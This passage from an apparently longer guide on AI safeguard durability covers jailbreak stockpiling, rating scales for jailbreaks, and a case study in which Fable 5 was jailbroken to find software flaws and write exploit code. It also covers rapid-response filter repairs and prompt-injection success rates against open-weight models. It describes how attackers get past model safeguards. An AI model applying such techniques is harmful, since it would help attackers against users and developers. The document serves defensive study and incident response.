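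The post says that using a jailbreak makes discovery more likely, but its formula uses the same half-life whether or not the attacker uses the jailbreak. An attacker who could use a jailbreak quietly now and still use it later would have less reason to wait. A saved jailbreak also has to work against the new model's safeguards. 0DIN's known jailbreaks included 130 that worked on Opus 4.7 and at least 11 that worked on Fable 5, so anyone saving them for the newer model might have found that most no longer worked.

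There is no direct evidence of such stockpiles, and the post's author considers it only reasonably likely that well-funded groups have them. If attackers are holding back breaks, measured break times overstate how long safeguards last. A cluster of breaks may then follow the release of a much more capable model, and survival estimates from earlier models would not predict that cluster.

To look for signs that attackers saved attacks until a new model's release, a developer can keep a private copy of the previous model and try every attack that appears after the release on it. If many of the attacks work there too, attackers could have been saving them, although they may have found them only when the new model drew their attention. Paying red teams well for their best attacks gives them a reason to report those attacks without waiting.

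### A template for a durability report

A durability report should let another team repeat the test and judge how widely the result applies. The example below uses the earlier durability requirement and invented results.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4.2 in the chat app, with the filter released on 3 March |
| Definition of a break | One method gets useful answers to at least 75% of 60 cybersecurity requests |
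| Attacker | No security training, a budget of $9,000 and a customer's access |
| Requirement | For eight months, 19 out of 20 such attackers need more than 25 days |
| Permitted methods | Adaptive attacks, published jailbreaks and other companies' models |
| Judges | Two experts, who disagreed on 4% of answers |
| Time to break | 20 testers: one succeeded on day 11, and 19 stopped without success on day 25 |
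| Statistical limit | Up to 22% of such attackers could succeed within 25 days (95% confidence) |
| Fixed attacks | None of 1,000 random combinations worked, so at most 0.3% of that set |
| Comparison with the old version | Four of 20 similar testers broke it within 25 days |
| Record in service | 90 days, with two known breaks, repaired after 6 and 12 days |
| Not tested | The API, very long conversations and attackers with inside information |
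| Valid until | 1 September, or the next change to the model or filter |

The measured result is exactly 19 out of 20, but the developer can't yet claim to meet the requirement. With only 20 testers, the true share of early successes could be more than four times the permitted 5%. If only one of 93 testers had succeeded, the evidence would be strong enough. The developer can recruit more testers, improve the safeguards and test again, or state a weaker requirement that the results support.

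## Repairing, restricting or withdrawing safeguards in service

Once someone finds a way past a safeguard, the developer has to decide how fast to act and how much of the service to restrict before a repair is ready. The developer's response has eight steps.

| Step | What the developer has to decide | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Who can report a jailbreak, and through which channel | Sending researchers to a form for ordinary complaints |
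| Reproduce it | Which version, route and number of attempts to test | Closing the report after a few failed attempts |
| Rate it | Which existing tools to compare it with | Rating how clever the jailbreak is, not what it adds |
| Contain it | How much to restrict until the repair is ready | Doing nothing until the repair is ready |
| Repair it | Whether to change the filter, the model or the software around them | Blocking only the wording in the report |
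| Test the repair | Which variants and harmless requests to include | Testing only the reported attack |
| Apply it to every route | Which other models and interfaces have the weakness | Repairing only the route named in the report |
| Disclose it | Whom to tell, how much and when | Publishing before the repair, or never |

In an emergency, such as a report that plausibly describes a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, the developer should restrict biology requests before it finishes the rating. It can't take back answers an attacker has already received, so waiting risks more harm than a mistaken restriction, which it can lift within hours.

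### Receiving and reproducing a report

Most companies make it hard for outsiders to report a jailbreak. Google refers people to the feedback tools in its products, where a user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found that neither lets a user describe the jailbreak method or guarantees a response. They suggest that companies may be reluctant to accept reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

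Bounties attract more reports, but the company that pays for a finding usually also grades it, and a low grade saves the company money and protects its reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, allow appeals to an independent expert and accept reports all year. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the weakness or a deadline had passed.

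Anthropic's reporting channel for Fable 5's cybersecurity jailbreaks meets some of these demands and also lets researchers send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. However, it does not pay researchers, and Anthropic has warned that those without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

After receiving a report of a jailbreak, staff should try it on the same version, settings and type of account that the researcher used, and check the logs to see which model answered. They should try it many times, because a jailbreak that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row (0.9⁵). Staff need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. They should also search stored traffic for earlier uses, because how long the jailbreak has been in use affects how quickly they have to act.

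### Rating a jailbreak

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many kinds of target and task it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

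In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity that adds up points for the four criteria. The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. The developer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous answer, a weakness with no quick repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when an attacker combines it with others.

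Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw when no other tool could find it would have scored high for capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cybersecurity and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. Each of its four factors gets a score from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each range:

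| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending or special access | Anyone can look it up |

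The first two factors measure severity, the other two measure likelihood, and together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other factors can move the rating in either direction. A jailbreak that any beginner can use therefore can't get a high rating if it provides no capability gain. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should deal with it under their ordinary policies.

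The framework is still a draft. Kumari reports that the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

Suppose a red team hired by the developer finds a jailbreak that makes a model discover software flaws and, separately, write malware. The answers are somewhat worse than those from the unprotected model, and an expert has to guide each conversation. A month later, someone posts the jailbreak online with software that automates it. After another six months, an open-weight model can do the same work without a jailbreak. The scores on the Forum's scale might be:

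| Factor | When the red team reports it | After it appears online | After the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 11 | Capability gain limits the rating |

The jailbreak barely changes during this time, but its rating should rise and then fall. The developer should therefore record the date and the comparison tools with every rating, and repeat the rating when a jailbreak leaks or a strong open-weight model appears.

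Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak no points for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps the technique secret. That score can be misleading even before a leak, because someone else may find the technique independently. Developers also have some discretion over which tools they compare the jailbreak with, so one that wants a low rating can choose the strongest rival model, even if few attackers can use it.

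Bounty programmes may reward different qualities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks out of 10 on the share of companies affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), how many harmful subjects the technique works on (30%) and how closely the answers match what the attacker wanted (30%). In its example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models scores 6.95. The formula doesn't compare jailbreaks with existing tools, so the same jailbreak could earn a good bounty and have no capability gain on the Forum's scale.

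### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, before any shared scale existed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that the finding reached the Trump administration, including through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. It's unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic.

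On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, claims by Amazon and another researcher reportedly alarmed officials, who reasoned that if people in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too.

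Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Under Anthropic's later criteria, the jailbreak would count as providing no capability gain and be rated CJS-0.

Many security experts agreed. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting software flaws, to review Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the model was doing ordinary defensive work, and that trying to block such work would only make the model worse for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Senator Mark Warner said export restrictions might sometimes be justified but needed a transparent process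 and consistent standards.

However, as Kahn points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so attackers could use the same technique to look for flaws. The code in Amazon's tests contained flaws that were already public and others that the researchers had planted. Weaker models also succeeded on that code, so Fable 5's answers added little, but the tests don't show whether the technique would have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that weaker models couldn't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The most direct check would be to use the technique on code with flaws that every weaker model had missed, and count how many Fable 5 found.

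Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic didn't say how many. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, though blocking it does hinder defenders, as she said it would. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

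The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to other companies' cloud platforms later. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that some users then complained about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on programming. The article also calls for a more predictable process. It discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, is on Amazon's board.

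Containment was the weakest step in the incident response. Restricting only cybersecurity uses wouldn't have satisfied the order, which covered both models entirely. If Anthropic had already been able to verify nationality, it could have kept the service open to American users. The staged return of Mythos 5 shows that both sides eventually accepted access for a known group of users. A developer that identifies such a group before an incident has an alternative to suspending everyone.

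Anthropic's 99% figure also covers only the reported technique, so it provides little evidence about variants. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a test published four weeks after the return, but the test used only fixed attacks.

### Repairing from a few examples

A developer often has only one or two examples of a new jailbreak. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues tested whether that was enough to block similar attacks. Their method, called rapid response, has a language model write many variations of each example, then trains an input filter on them. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best version cut the success rate of other attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variants of those strategies by a factor of more than 15.

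After a rapid response, an attack that had worked 60% of the time would succeed at most 0.25% of the time in its original form and 4% as a new variant. At a 4% success rate, an attacker still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts (1 − 0.96²⁵). Rapid response therefore works best when the developer also limits retries, for example by suspending accounts after repeated blocks.

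Later results suggest that a filter trained this way is much better at stopping close variants of known attacks than at stopping new methods. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week had this weakness. The UK AI Security Institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 Sol to find jailbreaks similar to the one OpenAI had repaired.

Google has defended its lack of a reporting programme by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a filter may stop one class within days while the weakness in the model's safety training remains. Developers should treat a quick filter repair as temporary and add the jailbreak to the next round of safety training.

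Developers should also test a repair on attack variants from a separate red team that hasn't seen the new training examples. If, for example, a repair reduces the original attack's success rate from 92% to 0.5% but the red team's variants still succeed 31% of the time, the filter has probably learned the attack's wording rather than its method. The developer can keep the repair but shouldn't lift any other restrictions yet.

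Harmless requests in the test should resemble the attack. If a jailbreak is disguised as a programming task, the test should include real programming tasks, because a filter that blocks many of them may barely change the false positive rate across all traffic. After testing, the developer can use its inventory to find every route that could give the same harmful help and apply the repair there. It should keep the affected subject blocked on any route that can't yet run the repair.

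### Telling other people

Other developers should hear about a serious jailbreak before the public does, because it may work on their models too. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the agreement. Developers outside the Forum need another channel for this information.

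Sharing information with other companies doesn't replace a report to the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing safety knowledge on an ongoing basis from formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying incident. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them.

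A government that requires incident reports has to decide which incidents qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and covers thresholds for mandatory reporting and voluntary reports of near misses. A government could require reports of jailbreaks above a certain severity rating and accept voluntary reports of the rest. A universal jailbreak that a red team found before anyone misused it would be a near miss, and other developers could learn from it.

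Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication. Their model is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool still depends on companies choosing to respond.

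The public notice should identify the affected versions, the kind of harm, the dates of discovery and repair, and any evidence of misuse. It can leave out the attack prompt. Customers need the version numbers most, because some will be using an old model through another provider.

### When to restrict, retire or withdraw

Whether a developer can keep the service open during a repair depends on how long an attacker needs. In the earlier worked example, a harmful project required 40 days of access. If stored traffic shows that someone began using a jailbreak 12 days ago and the repair will take 20 days, the attacker would get 32 days, so the developer could leave access open, although the records may have missed earlier use. If the repair will take 35 days, the attacker would get 47, so the developer has to restrict access within the next 28 days. When a single answer could cause serious harm,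 the developer should restrict access at once.

The restriction should be the narrowest one that reliably prevents the harm:

| Response | When it is appropriate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the technique | A filter can recognise it and its variants | More false positives |
| Send the subject to a less capable model | The jailbreak works across one subject | Honest users get worse answers on that subject |
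| Limit the subject to verified users | Defenders or researchers still need the capability | Some legitimate users can't get verified |
| Retire one version | The version is dangerous and can't run current safeguards | Customers have to move to another version |
| Withdraw the whole model | Nothing narrower works before serious harm is possible | Everyone loses the model |

A developer should retire an old version once the work of protecting it exceeds its value to customers, even if nobody has yet reported misuse. It should set a shutdown date and keep to it. Advising customers to upgrade isn't enough. Many web servers still accepted SSL 2.0 years after it was banned. Before the shutdown date, the developer has to find any newer model that uses the old one as its fallback and test a replacement.

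Withdrawal is justified when a jailbreak is broad, adds a serious capability and leaves no time for repair. It prevents much less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Moussouris made this argument about Fable 5, and it's also why both rating schemes give so much weight to capability gain. A developer that withdraws a model should state the conditions for restoring it, or commercial pressure may determine the timing. Those conditions could include a repair that passes tests against new variants and a limit on false positives.

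Staff also need to know who can order each response at night or during a holiday. The developer can rehearse by sending a fictional report through the real channel and measuring how long each step takes. If a rehearsal takes 12 days but the durability requirement is based on a response within 10, the developer has to speed up its response or strengthen the safeguards.

### Models with published weights

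The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict or withdraw copies that other people already have. It can publish a repaired version, warn users and ask hosting companies to add filters or remove the old version. But someone who wants help with something harmful can keep the old copy.

Repaired versions are more useful against prompt injection, because the person running the model usually wants the protection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. The attackers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, said that organisations hosting an open-weight model themselves want reasonable protection built in from the start. Most of them would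 have good reason to install a version that resisted these attacks better.

When the risk is deliberate misuse, the developer has to decide whether to withdraw a model before publishing its weights. Hosting the model first can reveal jailbreaks, but fixing them won't protect a published copy whose owner can remove the refusals. The developer therefore has to test what the model can do with every safeguard off, including after fine-tuning on dangerous material. If the results would justify withdrawing a hosted model, the developer shouldn't publish the weights.
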